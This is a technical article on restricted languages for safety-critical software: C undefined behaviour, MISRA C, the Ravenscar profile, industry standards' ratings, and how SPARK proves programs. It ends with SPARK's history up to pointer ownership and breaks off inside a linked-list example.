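# SPARK Ada, MISRA C and the Ravenscar Profile: Restricted Languages for Safety-Critical Software

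## What a safety-critical language subset is

A language subset is a programming language with some of its features forbidden, so that programs are easier to check or harder to get wrong. Engineers commonly use one to write safety-critical software, such as the software in flight controls, railway signalling and car brakes, where a failure can injure or kill people. They usually start with C or Ada and exclude the features that have caused trouble or that their checking tools can't handle. C grew out of work that began at Bell Labs in 1969, and it remains the usual language for embedded systems, the computers built into machines. The US Department of Defense commissioned Ada in the 1970s for its own embedded software. SPARK is a subset of Ada, MISRA C is a rule book for C, and the Ravenscar profile limits how an Ada program may run several activities at once.

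### Why full C is hard to trust

Three lines of C show the difficulty. Svoboda, in *Undefined Behavior in the C Programming Language*, a draft paper for the committee that maintains the C standard, gives them as an example of a common bug:

```c
if (x + 1 > x) {
    x++;
}
```

Here `x` is a signed integer, a whole number that may be negative, and the programmer wants to add one to it only if the result fits in the type. The programmer expects that adding one to the largest value wraps round to a negative number, so that the comparison fails and `x` keeps its value. But the C standard does not define what happens when a signed integer overflows, so a compiler may assume that it never does. Under that assumption, `x + 1` is always greater than `x`, so many compilers delete the test. The compiled program then adds one every time, even when `x` already holds the largest value.

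Compilers tend to delete such guards only at higher optimisation settings. Programmers usually build and debug at lower settings, where the guards work as intended. Svoboda warns that bugs of this kind can therefore get past many tests.

Overflow of this sort is undefined behaviour, an error for which the language standard imposes no requirement on what the program will do. Writing past the end of an array and dividing by zero are other cases. *Undefined Behavior*, a table from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, lists the cases given in the current C standard, C23. *Undefined behaviour in C23*, a post to a forum for compiler writers, puts the total at 221.

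Unspecified behaviour and implementation-defined behaviour are milder kinds of looseness. For unspecified behaviour, the standard allows two or more outcomes and lets the compiler pick any of them each time. The order in which a program evaluates the two calls in `f() + g()` is unspecified, so if both functions change the same variable, the sum may differ between two compilers that both obey the standard. For implementation-defined behaviour, the compiler's makers must choose one outcome and document it. A common example is the size of an ordinary integer, which a programmer can look up and rely on, but which may differ on another processor.

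According to Svoboda, the committee left some of these gaps deliberately. To define what happens when a program writes outside an array, the standard would have to require compilers to insert a range check before the write, and people choose C partly because it does no such checking. Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill (2018) give a less obvious case in *The MISRA C Coding Standard and its Role in the Development*. Shifting a 32-bit number left by 32 places ought to push out every bit and leave zero. However, Intel processors since the 286 use only the lowest five bits of the shift count, so they treat a shift by 32 as a shift by 0 and leave the number unchanged. The committee left the case undefined rather than require compilers to add instructions on those processors to produce zero.

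The gaps are narrowing slowly. Uecker's *Ghosts and Demons* reviews the 87 cases that concern the core language and reports that by February 2025 the committee had voted changes to 26 of them into the next edition of C. Some of the memory errors are much harder to remove, because detecting them takes a lot of computation or would break compatibility with existing compiled code. Bagnara and colleagues expect C to keep its character for the foreseeable future, at least in embedded work, and conclude that critical applications need a subset. They work for BUGSENG, which sells tools for checking such subsets, so they have a commercial interest in that conclusion, but anyone with a compiler can check the examples.

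### Three kinds of restriction

SPARK, MISRA C and Ravenscar restrict different things, and a single increment, adding one to `x`, is enough to tell them apart.

In SPARK the programmer can attach a contract to the increment, a machine-readable statement of what it requires and what it guarantees. The contract might require that `x` is below its maximum before the call, and guarantee that `x` is larger by one afterwards. A proving tool then tries to show that every caller meets the requirement and that no path through the code can overflow. If the proof succeeds, no input can cause an overflow, even one nobody thought to test. This is feasible because SPARK, a provable subset of Ada, omits the parts of the language whose effect depends on the compiler or is too complex to reason about.

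MISRA C, named after the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association, is a coding standard: a list of rules for writing C source code. Programmers who follow it still use an ordinary C compiler. The rules ban undefined behaviour and limit features that people easily misread. The increment above breaks a rule as soon as `x` can reach its maximum, but a person or a tool has to notice. The team gets no proof, but its code has fewer pitfalls and a colleague can review it in reasonable time. The team also has a written justification wherever it had good reason to break a rule. Bagnara and colleagues suggest thinking of the process as a guided peer review.

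Neither a contract nor a coding rule of this kind determines *when* the increment will run. A controller typically runs several tasks on one processor, such as one that reads a sensor and another that moves a valve, and they interrupt one another. Full Ada lets a program create tasks while it runs, abort them, and have them wait for each other in elaborate ways, which makes it very hard or impossible to calculate the longest time a given task might take to respond. The Ravenscar profile forbids those features and leaves a fixed set of tasks with simple forms of waiting, so engineers can calculate worst-case response times. A profile is a named set of restrictions that the compiler enforces when one directive in the program switches them on. Since the Ravenscar profile concerns tasks and SPARK mainly concerns values, a project can use both, and some do.

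### Static analysis, soundness and false alarms

All three restrictions exist to help some form of checking, much of it static analysis, in which a tool examines the source code without running it. Testing cannot replace static analysis, because a function that takes two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 18 billion billion, and each test tries only one. A static analyser considers whole ranges of inputs together by approximation, which at some points in the program is too coarse to give an answer.

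What the tool's makers do with those points matters a good deal. Bagnara and colleagues set out the options:

- The tool can keep quiet wherever it is unsure. Engineers then see no false positives, which are warnings where there is no fault, but the tool may produce false negatives, which are faults that draw no warning.
- It can report every uncertain point as a violation. That removes the false negatives and may bring in false positives, sometimes a great many.
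- It can report the uncertain points separately, as cautions, so that the possible false alarms at least sit in a pile of their own.

An analysis is sound if it never passes a program that has the fault it looks for, which means it has no false negatives for that kind of fault. Soundness is a strong property, but a tool could achieve it by flagging every line of every program, which would make the tool useless. A claim of soundness therefore means little unless the reader also knows how many false alarms the tool raises. Soundness also covers only the fault in question. A sound check for overflow will pass a program that computes the wrong braking distance, provided that the wrong number fits in its variable.

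Bagnara and colleagues observe that users of bug finders tolerate missed faults but not false alarms, and that the developers of the Clang Static Analyzer, a free bug finder, therefore work to avoid false alarms with little regard for the faults it misses. A team that must show compliance with a rule has the opposite priorities. A false alarm takes up some of an engineer's time, but if a tool can miss violations, the team must look for them by some other method.

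A subset can ease the trade-off. MISRA C forbids recursion, in which a function calls itself directly or through other functions. A tool can check this rule by drawing a graph of which functions call which and looking for loops. But when a program calls a function through a pointer, it picks the function while running, so the graph has no definite arrow for that call. A tool that must not miss any recursion has to flag every such call. If the team also agrees not to call functions through pointers, this simple check produces no false positives, as Bagnara and colleagues point out. Most of the technical argument for subsets is that they exclude constructs that tools can't analyze precisely.

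### What the industry standards require

Regulators and customers usually restrict these choices. Each industry has a standard for developing critical software, which grades software by how dangerous a failure would be. This grade, called the integrity level, determines how strict development must be. Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill (2021), in *A Rationale-Based Classification of MISRA C Guidelines*, report that the most important of these standards either mandate or strongly recommend a restricted subset for critical programs in C. They name the standards for aviation, rail, cars and medical devices, and IEC 61508, a general standard for industrial equipment.

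IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the most demanding. The safety consultancy exida reprints the standard's ratings for C. The railway standard EN 50716 uses the same four levels and adds Basic Integrity below them. Its full text is in CENELEC's *NEK EN 50716:2023* (2023).

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C without restrictions (IEC 61508) | recommended | no recommendation | not recommended | not recommended |
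| C with a subset, a coding standard and static analysis (IEC 61508) | highly recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended |
| Coding standard, any language (EN 50716) | highly recommended | highly recommended | mandatory | mandatory |
| Static analysis (EN 50716) | highly recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended |
| Formal proof (EN 50716) | recommended | recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended |

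Under the railway standard, a team that skips a "highly recommended" technique must record its reasons and say what it did instead, unless it follows one of the combinations that the standard approves in advance. The top two rows show that a team must justify using plain C at SIL 3, while C with a subset and an analyser gets the best grade available. The exida article finds it surprising that these additions seem to be enough to make the language acceptable.

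EN 50716 replaces the older railway standard, EN 50128, which the catalogue entry for CENELEC's *EN 50128:2011* (2012) lists as withdrawn with effect from 30 October 2026. Software that a supplier developed under the old standard may still count as compliant. *CENELEC EN 50128*, a guide by AdaCore, which sells Ada and SPARK tools, shows that the old standard described "Language Subset" as a technique in its own right. According to AdaCore's *What is EN 50128?*, the standard also highly recommended Ada from SIL 1 to SIL 4, while it only recommended C and C++.

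The new standard's table of design techniques has no separate line for subsets, and its table of suitable languages lists properties instead of names. Language restrictions now appear in the coding standard, which CENELEC defines as "rules and restrictions on a given programming language" that avoid potential faults. CENELEC advises against features including recursion, pointers, dynamic memory and unconditional jumps, which comes close to describing a subset. At SIL 3 and SIL 4 the language must also have defined operational semantics, meaning that it specifies exactly what each construct will do. On a strict reading, full C fails that test in 221 places, and a C project has to rely on its coding standard to compensate. Formal proof remains optional even at these highest levels, since an approved combination of techniques may contain either formal proof or static analysis, alongside testing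 and a measure of how much of the code the tests reached.

For cars, ISO 26262 uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) from A to D, with D for the highest risk. *ISO 26262*, a page by the tool vendor LDRA, explains that engineers assign the level based on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how far the driver could control it. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) describes the standard's grades, which are a double plus for highly recommended, a single plus for recommended and a circle for no recommendation either way. The 2018 edition lists the use of language subsets among the topics that a project's coding guidelines must cover, and gives it a double plus at all four levels. The Safety-Critical Rust Consortium's *ISO 26262 vs. Rust Gap Analysis* was still using that edition to assess Rust in March 2026.

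**Aviation.** DO-178C, published in 2011, classifies software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic for the aircraft, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. Unlike the other standards, it sets objectives instead of rating techniques, so it has no ratings to compare with those in the table above. One objective is that source code conforms to the project's own code standards, which the developer must write and defend. Bagnara and colleagues still count DO-178C among the standards that call for a language subset.

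These grades are the judgement of committees that included experienced engineers. That judgement has some value, but the tables contain no defect rates or costs, so they don't show whether restricting the language makes software safer or how much it costs to do so.

They were also developed for human programmers. At every level, EN 50716 forbids the person who implemented a piece of software from verifying it, so that one person's misconception does not pass through both stages. The standard marks artificial intelligence as not recommended from SIL 1 to SIL 4, but does so in a table about software architecture. EVS's *EN 50716:2023/prA1:2026* (2026), the catalogue entry for a draft amendment, says that the working group intends to clarify this, because the table does not strictly apply to the tools that developers use. Language models now write a good deal of code, and a rule meant to prevent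 mistakes by a tired or overconfident engineer may be more or less useful for that code, or may affect it differently.

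## How SPARK proves properties of a program

SPARK's designers built the language around formal proof. The programmer writes code and contracts, and an analysis tool called GNATprove turns them into logical formulas for automatic provers to work on. Chapman, Dross, Matthews and colleagues (2024), in *Co-Developing Programs and Their Proof of Correctness*, explain the process with a short procedure that sets part of an array to zero. Its declaration looks like this:

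```ada
type Index is new Integer;
type Element is new Integer;
type Table is array (Index range <>) of Element
  with Dynamic_Predicate => Table'First = 1 and Table'Last >= 0;

procedure Set_Range_To_Zero (T : in out Table; From, To : Index)
  with
    Pre  => From in T'Range and To in T'Range,
    Post => T = (T'Old with delta From .. To => 0);
```

A `Table` is an array of integers whose positions start at 1. The words `in out` mean that the procedure may read and change `T`. The last two lines are the contract. The precondition requires `From` and `To` to be valid positions in the table. The postcondition guarantees that, when the procedure ends, the elements from `From` to `To` are zero and all others have the same values as in the original table, `T'Old`.

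The body of the procedure contains more proof than program:

```ada
procedure Set_Range_To_Zero (T : in out Table; From, To : Index) is
   T_Entry : constant Table := T with Ghost;
begin
   for J in From .. To loop
      T (J) := 0;
      pragma Loop_Invariant (Is_Range_Zero (T, From, J));
      pragma Loop_Invariant
        (for all K in T'Range =>
           (if K not in From .. To then T (K) = T_Entry (K)));
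   end loop;
end Set_Range_To_Zero;
```

The delivered program contains only the loop and the assignment `T (J) := 0`. `T_Entry`, a copy of the original table, is ghost code. Programmers write ghost code only for specification or proof, and the compiler normally leaves it out. `Is_Range_Zero` is a ghost function that returns true if every element between two positions is zero. GNATprove checks that ghost code cannot affect the rest of the program, so the proof still applies when the ghost code is removed.

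### Flow analysis

After checking that the code stays within the SPARK subset, GNATprove performs flow analysis, which traces how information moves between variables. It looks for variables that the program reads before giving them a value, and for statements that have no effect on any result. AdaCore's *Flow Analysis* gives the example of an incorrect swap, `Tmp := X; X := Y; Y := X;`. GNATprove warns that the first statement is ineffective because nothing uses `Tmp` afterwards, which helps the programmer find the mistake in the third.

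Flow analysis also looks for aliasing, where two names refer to the same data, so changing one also changes the other. If the programmer lists the global variables that a subprogram may read or write, GNATprove checks the list against the code. `Set_Range_To_Zero` uses no global variables. Because its parameter `T` is `in out`, GNATprove checks at every call that the caller has already filled the table.

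Flow analysis is about as fast as compilation and is sound for the errors it covers. But it causes false alarms because it ignores the values of variables. Suppose a procedure sets `R` to `-X` if `X < 0` then, in a separate statement, sets `R` to `X` if `X >= 0`. One of the two tests must succeed, but flow analysis also includes a path on which both fail, and warns that `R` may have no value. The programmer can avoid the warning by using a single `if`-`else` statement.

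The later proof is sound only if the team has dealt with these messages first. The proof assumes that each variable holds a value of its type, which may be false for an uninitialised variable.

### The loop invariant

`From` and `To` can be any valid positions, so the number of passes through the loop isn't known in advance. GNATprove can replace a simple loop with copies of its body, one for each pass, but only if the loop has fewer than 20 passes, according to AdaCore's *How to Write Loop Invariants*. Other loops need proof by induction, which automatic provers generally can't do, as Chapman and colleagues note. The programmer therefore supplies a loop invariant, a statement that holds on every pass, and the provers only have to check it.

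The first invariant above states that, after the pass for position `J`, every element from `From` to `J` is zero. The second states that elements outside the chosen range still have their original values. Although the loop never touches those elements, the second statement matters because GNATprove reasons about earlier passes only through the invariant, and would otherwise have to allow for a change to any element of `T`. Such statements are called frame conditions, and according to AdaCore, programmers very commonly forget them. GNATprove can generate some of them itself, including this one, so the procedure is provable even if the programmer leaves it out. It can't generate them when, for example, a loop updates an array at positions that depend on the loop counter in a more complicated way.

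An invariant can be true but too weak to be useful. `True`, for example, holds on every pass of every loop but doesn't help prove anything. AdaCore gives the more realistic example of a binary search, which repeatedly checks the element halfway between `Left` and `Right` and discards half of the array. Without an invariant, GNATprove cannot prove that the halfway position lies inside the array, because at the start of a pass it can use only the types of `Left` and `Right`. An invariant stating that both stay within the array's bounds is enough for that check. Proving the postcondition requires a stronger invariant that states where the value being searched for can still be.

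### Verification conditions and provers

GNATprove next translates the code and contracts into Why3, an intermediate language for program proof, and generates verification conditions from them. If the provers establish every condition, the code meets its contracts.

The main conditions for `Set_Range_To_Zero` are short in ordinary notation. Let *n* be the last position in the table and T₀ the table on entry. The precondition gives 1 ≤ From ≤ *n* and 1 ≤ To ≤ *n*. Let Inv(T, J) stand for the two invariants together: T is zero from From to J, and matches T₀ everywhere outside From to To. The provers must then show that:

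1. If From ≤ J ≤ To, then 1 ≤ J ≤ *n*, so the assignment never writes outside the table.
2. If From ≤ To, and T₁ is T₀ with element From set to zero, then Inv(T₁, From). The invariant holds on the first pass.
3. If Inv(T, J) and J < To, and T₂ is T with element J + 1 set to zero, then Inv(T₂, J + 1). Each pass preserves the invariant.
4. If Inv(T, To), then T equals T₀ with zeros from From to To, which is the postcondition. If From > To, the loop does not run, and T₀ meets the postcondition as it stands because there is nothing to set to zero.

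Conditions 2 and 3 are the base case and inductive step of a proof by induction, and each is now easy to prove. In condition 3, the elements up to J are zero by assumption, and the assignment has just set element J + 1 to zero. That element is inside the chosen range, so the elements outside the range are still unchanged.

GNATprove also generates conditions for the contracts themselves, because it treats an error in evaluating a contract like an error in the code. For example, the precondition `X + Y in Integer` is meant to rule out overflow in a sum, but its own addition can overflow. AdaCore's *Subprogram Contracts* shows a safer precondition for a procedure that adds `Incr` to `Total`. It requires that `Incr` is not negative and that `Total <= Integer'Last - Incr`, where `Integer'Last` is the largest `Integer` value.

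GNATprove mainly uses three open-source provers, Alt-Ergo, cvc5 and Z3. Each looks for values that make a condition's assumptions true and its conclusion false. If it can show that no such values exist, the condition holds. GNATprove splits assertions into separate conditions at each "and" because the provers have different strengths. Chapman and colleagues report that more than one prover can prove most conditions, but that on large projects hundreds or thousands of conditions can each be proved by only one.

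*Industrial Applications of Static Verification* (Chapman, 2016) gives figures for iFACTS, a set of tools for British air traffic controllers with about 250,000 lines of SPARK. The proof that no run-time error can occur involved 152,000 verification conditions, and SPARK's proof tools proved 98.76% of them automatically. For the remaining 1,900 or so, engineers had to write lemmas, which are auxiliary facts that help a prover.

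### When a condition fails

Suppose the programmer had left `To in T'Range` out of the precondition. Condition 1 would then be false, since a caller could pass 11 for `To` with a table of ten elements, and the loop would try to write to position 11. GNATprove would report that the "array index check might fail". It can often add a counterexample, a set of values that leads to the failure. *How the Analyzer can Help the User Help the Analyzer* (Moy, 2021) describes how GNATprove narrows the message down to the smallest part of a property that it cannot prove.

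The message includes the word "might" because correct code can also trigger it. A proof can fail because the program or its contract is wrong, because the provers lack information, or because they are not powerful enough. *Explaining Counterexamples* (Becker, Lourenço and Marché, 2021) points out that each cause needs a different remedy and that the prover cannot identify which one applies.

A counterexample often helps explain why a proof fails. AdaCore's *Proof of Program Integrity* describes a procedure that raises `X` towards a limit `C`, which the program initially sets to 100. The code is correct for that limit, but GNATprove cannot prove the postcondition and gives a counterexample in which `C` is 0 and `X` goes from 0 to 10. The programmer had assumed, but not stated, that `C` would stay at 100. Declaring `C` as a constant makes the postcondition provable.

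Weakness in the provers is harder to deal with. The same course includes a function for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Once the provers have established that the result divides both A − B and B, they must prove that it divides A. The proof takes one line on paper, but Alt-Ergo, cvc5 and Z3 all fail to find it, even when given a minute. Multiplication, division and remainders are difficult for general-purpose provers. In such cases the programmer has to add assertions or ghost code to break the argument into steps the provers can manage.

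An unproved check also weakens the results after it, because GNATprove considers only executions in which all earlier checks succeeded. AdaCore's *How to Use GNATprove in a Team* explains that if a program contains the same assertion twice in a row, the tool may fail to prove the first and then report the second as proved. Even one unproved check may therefore leave many later results in doubt.

### Why Ada suits proof

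Ada already provided much of the information that provers need. In C, a square-root function declared as `int Sqrt (int x);` gives a compiler enough to generate a call, but Chapman observes that the declaration specifies almost nothing about the result. The SPARK version limits the input to the range 0 to 1,000,000 and the output to 0 to 1,000, and a postcondition defines the output as the square root rounded down.

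Ranges like these can be enough to settle an overflow check. AdaCore and Thales' *Implementation Guidance for the Adoption of SPARK* (2020) advises programmers to replace general types such as `Integer` with narrower ones, and suggests a length between 0 and 65,535. Two additions show the difference:

```ada
subtype Length is Integer range 0 .. 65_535;

function Add_Any (A, B : Integer) return Integer is (A + B);
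--  overflow check might fail

function Add_Lengths (A, B : Length) return Integer is (A + B);
--  overflow check proved
```

Two arbitrary integers can add up to more than 2,147,483,647, the largest value of a 32-bit integer, but two lengths add up to 131,070 at most. The second addition therefore can't overflow, and the provers can prove this without a contract. However, GNATprove must now prove that every value the program stores in a `Length` is in range.

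In C, the result of `f() + g()` can depend on which function is called first. The order makes no difference with ordinary SPARK functions because they have no side effects, meaning that they cannot change any variable outside themselves. Contracts can also call such functions safely, as the loop invariant does with `Is_Range_Zero`. Programmers who need a function with side effects must mark it as such and call it only on the right-hand side of an assignment.

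Ada also lets programs pass whole arrays as parameters without explicit pointers (SPARK did not support pointers until 2019). Ada divides each module into a specification, which other modules can see, and a body, which contains the code. Contracts go in the specification, so GNATprove can analyse a caller before anyone has written the body of the subprogram it calls.

### Modular proof

GNATprove analyses each subprogram separately and uses contracts to connect the results. When it analyses a body, it assumes the precondition and tries to prove the postcondition. When it analyses a call, it tries to prove the precondition and then assumes the postcondition. It normally uses nothing else about the called subprogram's body.

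Course notes from the University of Edinburgh illustrate this with a procedure `Increment`, which adds one to `X` and requires `X` to be below the largest integer. Another procedure calls it twice and requires `X` to be at least two below the largest integer. Both calls are safe, but if `Increment` has no postcondition, GNATprove can prove only the first, because the contract allows `X` to have any value after that call. Adding the postcondition `X = X'Old + 1` lets GNATprove prove the second call too. GNATprove makes an exception for simple local subprograms without contracts, which it can analyse as if their code stood at the point of call.

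Programmers therefore have to write down facts that they would otherwise keep in their heads. If a caller's own code doesn't establish a precondition, the caller needs a similar precondition, and so on up the chain of calls until the condition is known to hold. In return, a team can prove parts of an unfinished program and doesn't have to prove the whole program again after a change inside one body.

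### Levels of assurance

A team can decide how much to prove in each part of a program. AdaCore and Thales defined a scale of levels, which AdaCore's *Applying SPARK in Practice* sets out in its current form. At the lowest level, Stone, the code merely belongs to the SPARK subset and may still crash. The other four carry guarantees:

| Level | What the analysis establishes | What this means for `Set_Range_To_Zero` |
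|---|---|---|
| Bronze | No reads of uninitialised data, no harmful aliasing, no unintended use of global variables | Callers supply a filled table, and the procedure uses no other variables |
| Silver | Absence of run-time errors, such as overflow, division by zero or an invalid index | The loop never writes outside the table |
| Gold | Key properties that the team has chosen | For example, the chosen range is zero afterwards |
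| Platinum | Full functional correctness, with contracts that specify every output | The chosen range is zero and every other element is unchanged |

Silver and Gold use the same run of the tool and differ only in what the team has written in its contracts. The difference between Gold and Platinum can matter too, since a procedure that wiped the entire table would satisfy the Gold contract in this example.

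AdaCore recommends Bronze for as much of the code as possible and Silver as the default for critical software. It reserves Gold for selected properties and considers Platinum seldom worth the cost. Some projects mix levels. In SHOLIS, a system that helps helicopters operate safely from naval ships, the developers took the SIL 4 code to Platinum and the rest to Silver.

A program proved to Silver, the usual target, has no run-time errors, but it can still do the wrong thing. A blog post by AdaCore contains a function called `Saturate`, which should cap a 16-bit reading at an upper bound. The programmer used `Max`, which returns the larger of two numbers, instead of `Min`. The larger of two valid 16-bit numbers is always a valid 16-bit number, so the function cannot overflow or crash. But when the upper bound is 65,535, it turns a reading of 32,767 into 65,535 instead of leaving it unchanged.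 GNATprove finds the mistake only because the programmer also wrote a contract that states the correct result. If the contract had contained the same mistake, the proof would have succeeded.

### What a proof rests on

ISO/IEC's *Draft SPARK Annex* (2011) warns that claims of soundness always rest on assumptions. Contracts are the assumptions most open to error. Following the computer scientist John Rushby, Chapman and colleagues require that specifications not contradict one another, because anything follows from a contradiction, and that they describe the software's surroundings correctly. GNATprove can warn about preconditions that are always false and code that no execution can reach, both of which may be symptoms of a contradiction. These warnings are off by default because each one takes about a second of prover time. No tool can check the second requirement, for example that a contract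 describes the right braking distance.

The proof also depends on the compiler and the hardware. GNATprove analyses source code, but the processor runs machine code, so the proof holds for the running program only if the compiler translates the source correctly. According to AdaCore, the team must also compile and analyse the program with the same settings, describe the target processor accurately to the tool, and use hardware that follows the usual standard for floating-point arithmetic. GNATprove does not check whether the program could run out of memory, so the team has to check that separately.

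The provers may contain faults, and they do not check one another's results. According to AdaCore's *How to View GNATprove Output*, the tool calls each prover only on checks that the earlier ones have not proved, so a single faulty prover can cause a false condition to be accepted as proved. Developers can test for such faults. When engineers at Altran Praxis extended the prover in an older version of SPARK, they first proved the new rules sound with a separate tool. They then added test cases that the prover should be unable to prove, which they made by removing one necessary assumption at a time from provable conditions.

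Most programs also contain code outside SPARK, in full Ada, C or assembly language. When SPARK code calls such a subprogram, GNATprove assumes that the subprogram meets its contract. Calls from unanalysed code into SPARK code carry a similar risk. Teams that have reached Silver often compile without run-time checks to make the program faster. If unanalysed code then calls `Set_Range_To_Zero` with a position beyond the end of the table, the procedure will overwrite whatever lies there, despite its proof. Engineers can also tell GNATprove to accept a claim without proof, and somebody has to review each one.

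In the chip maker NVIDIA's published development process, *Traceability to GNATprove Assumptions* matches each assumption in AdaCore's list with a step meant to cover it. The process forbids floating-point arithmetic, so the assumption about it no longer matters. The compiler and GNATprove take their settings from a single project file, so those settings can't differ. But the process relies on peer review for Ada code outside SPARK and for every message that an engineer has overridden.

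## How SPARK's provable subset grew from 1987 to pointers

The proof of `Set_Range_To_Zero` is short partly because SPARK leaves out some of Ada's features. SPARK's designers have generally excluded a feature until they had an analysis that could handle it. AdaCore still gives this reason for restricting pointers and tasks, saying that full support for either would put proof beyond current technology or require too much effort from programmers. Work on SPARK began in 1987, and the language now includes, in some form, most of the features that the first version excluded.

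### What the first SPARK left out

Bernard Carré and Trevor Jennings produced the first SPARK at the University of Southampton, with sponsorship from the British Ministry of Defence. Altran Praxis' manual *SPARK* (2011) reprints the original rationale from 1988. The Southampton team had already made a subset of Pascal by removing its dangerous features. Ada was much larger and its flaws were less well documented, so the team started from a small core, mostly features that Ada shares with Pascal. They then added the few others that large programs need, such as packages, which are Ada's modules.

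The rationale gives reasons for the main exclusions:

| Left out of Ada 83 | Main reason |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Nobody had yet defined their behaviour formally, and they can interact in extremely complex ways |
| Exception handlers | It is easier to prove that no exception occurs than to prove that a handler would always respond correctly |
| Generics, which are code templates that a programmer fills in with particular types | They complicate the definition of the language, and each use needs its own proof |
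| Pointers | Two pointers may lead to the same data, which is extremely difficult to model |
| Recursion, and arrays whose size depends on run-time values | They make it hard to calculate how much memory a program needs |
| Aliasing between parameters | The result may depend on the compiler |
| Side effects in functions | They prevent separate analysis of each subprogram |
| Overloading, where several subprograms share a name | It confuses programmers and gets in the way of proof |
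| `goto`, and `return` in the middle of a subprogram | Analysis is easier when control flow is simple and each loop has one entry point |

Aliasing between parameters is a problem even without pointers. For example, a procedure might have two `in out` parameters, both records with a field `Count`, and add 1 to `Count` in the first and then 10 to `Count` in the second. If a caller passes the same record for both and the compiler passes it by reference, `Count` goes up by 11. If the compiler passes copies and writes them back at the end, `Count` goes up by 1 or by 10, depending on which copy is written back last. Under Ada 83, such a program was erroneous, but compilers did not have to detect the error. SPARK's analysis tool, then called the Examiner, could detect it because every procedure had to list the global variables it used.

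Two further objections to pointers applied to any feature that allocates memory while the program runs. The designers did not trust compilers, so they expected teams to check the machine code against the source. That check requires a simple match between variables and memory addresses, which dynamic allocation destroys. Dynamic allocation also makes it difficult, and usually impossible, to establish how much memory a program needs.

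The designers left out some features to keep the language simple, although the tools could have handled them. They banned default parameter values because they considered them an aid to "lazy programming". They conceded that SPARK was "by no means the largest subset of Ada" that their methods could analyse. They wanted programmers to master the whole language, and asked readers to take "safe" in the phrase "safe subset" to mean "less dangerous".

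### From SPARK 95 to SPARK 2014

SPARK grew slowly at first. SPARK 95, based on Ada 95, gained child packages, which divide a large module into a hierarchy. In 2001 it gained integers that wrap round at a power of two, useful for checksums and cryptography. In 2002 it gained tagged types, Ada's basis for object-oriented programming, but not dynamic dispatch, in which a program chooses at run time which version of a subprogram to call. The Examiner could therefore still determine which code each call would run. Tasks returned in 2003, after the Ravenscar profile had defined a form of tasking with predictable behaviour.

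SPARK 95 also reduced what programmers had to write. Previously, every procedure needed an annotation stating which inputs each output depended on. In SPARK 95, programmers could instead mark each global variable as an input, an output or both, which was enough for the basic checks. The fuller dependency analysis became optional.

SPARK 2005 was initially identical to SPARK 95 and added little beyond some reserved words and attributes. The language was still strict. According to GCC's *SPARK_05* documentation, the compiler's SPARK 2005 checks reject pointer parameters, default parameter values, and any `return` before the end of a function. By 2011 generics had begun to come back, documented in a separate manual.

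A larger change followed when Ada 2012 added contracts to Ada itself. Until then, SPARK's annotations had been special comments such as `--# derives A from B, C;`, which the Examiner read and the compiler ignored. The SPARK team redesigned the language from scratch around Ada's own contracts and released it as SPARK 2014. They also rebuilt the analyser around Why3, newer provers and the GNAT compiler's front end, the part that reads and interprets source code. According to *Co-Developing Programs and Their Proof of Correctness*, the full compiler front end made it possible to bring back generics and arrays whose size depends on run-time values. Each use of a generic may still need its own proof, but this matters less when automatic provers do most of the proving.

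The new contracts are executable, so a team can test them like other code. Making contracts executable required changing their meaning. The old annotations followed mathematical conventions, under which division by zero in a contract was not an error. Research on ESC/Java, a checker for Java programs, had shown that programmers found this confusing, and GNATprove now treats such a division as an error.

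AdaCore's *Overview of SPARK Language* lists overloading, early returns and dynamic dispatch among the features now in the subset. Recursion is also allowed. To prove that a recursive subprogram ends, the programmer supplies a variant, such as a number that must get smaller with each call. The variant shows that the calls eventually stop, but not that they stop before the program runs out of memory, which was the original objection to recursion.

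### Pointers and ownership

Pointers returned in 2019. To see why they had been so difficult, suppose that `X` and `Y` point to integers and the provers have established that the integer behind `X` is 10. The program then sets the integer behind `Y` to 11. If both pointers lead to the same integer, `X` no longer points to 10. AdaCore's *Pointer Support and Dynamic Memory Management* explains that a tool allowing such aliasing would have to assume that any two pointers might be aliases, or ask programmers to state which ones could be.

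The solution was ownership, a rule that only one name at a time may modify the data behind a pointer. Several names may read the data, but only while none of them can change it. The Rust programming language had popularised the idea. In *Borrowing Safe Pointers from Rust in SPARK*, Jaloyan, Moy and Paskevich (2018) adapted it to a miniature version of SPARK and proved their rules sound.

A program can share or hand over a pointer in three ways. In Ada, `access` means a pointer, and `Int_Ptr` is a pointer type that the programmer has named:

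| Operation | Example | Who may use the data | What happens to `X` later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move | `Y : Int_Ptr := X;` | Only `Y` may read or change it | `X` stays unusable until the program assigns it a new value |
| Observe | `Y : access constant Integer := X;` | `X` and `Y` may both read it, but neither may change it | `X` regains its earlier rights when `Y` goes out of scope |
| Borrow | `Y : access Integer := X;` | Only `Y` may read or change it | `X` regains ownership when `Y` goes out of scope |

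The rules forbid some statements that would be harmless when run. Suppose a program moves a pointer from `X` to `Y`, sets the integer behind `Y` to 11, and then asserts that the integer behind `X` is 11. The assertion is true, since both pointers still hold the same address, but GNATprove rejects it because the program may no longer read the data through `X`. Since no permitted statement can detect the alias, GNATprove can treat the move as if it had copied the integer. The provers then receive much the same kind of formula as for a program without pointers. The main addition is a check that a pointer is not null each time the program follows it.

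### A linked list, rejected and accepted

A linked list is a chain of cells, each holding some data and a pointer to the next cell. Dross and Kanig, in *Recursive Data Structures in SPARK*, use a procedure that sets every element of such a list to zero. This version is ordinary Ada:

```ada
procedure Set_All_To_Zero (X : in out List) is
   Y : List := X;
begin
   while Y /= null loop
      Y.Data := 0;
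      Y := Y.Next;
   end loop;
end Set_All_To_Zero;
```

GNATprove rejects it. `List` is a named pointer type, so declaring `Y` moves ownership of the list from `X` to `Y`. After the loop zeroes the first cell, `Y := Y.Next` moves the rest of the list into `Y` and leaves the first cell without an owner. The same happens to each cell in turn. `X` is an `in out` parameter, so it must own its list again when the procedure ends, but by then `Y` is null and has no list to move back into `X`.

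To make the procedure acceptable, the programmer changes one line:

```ada
   Y : access List_Cell := X;
```

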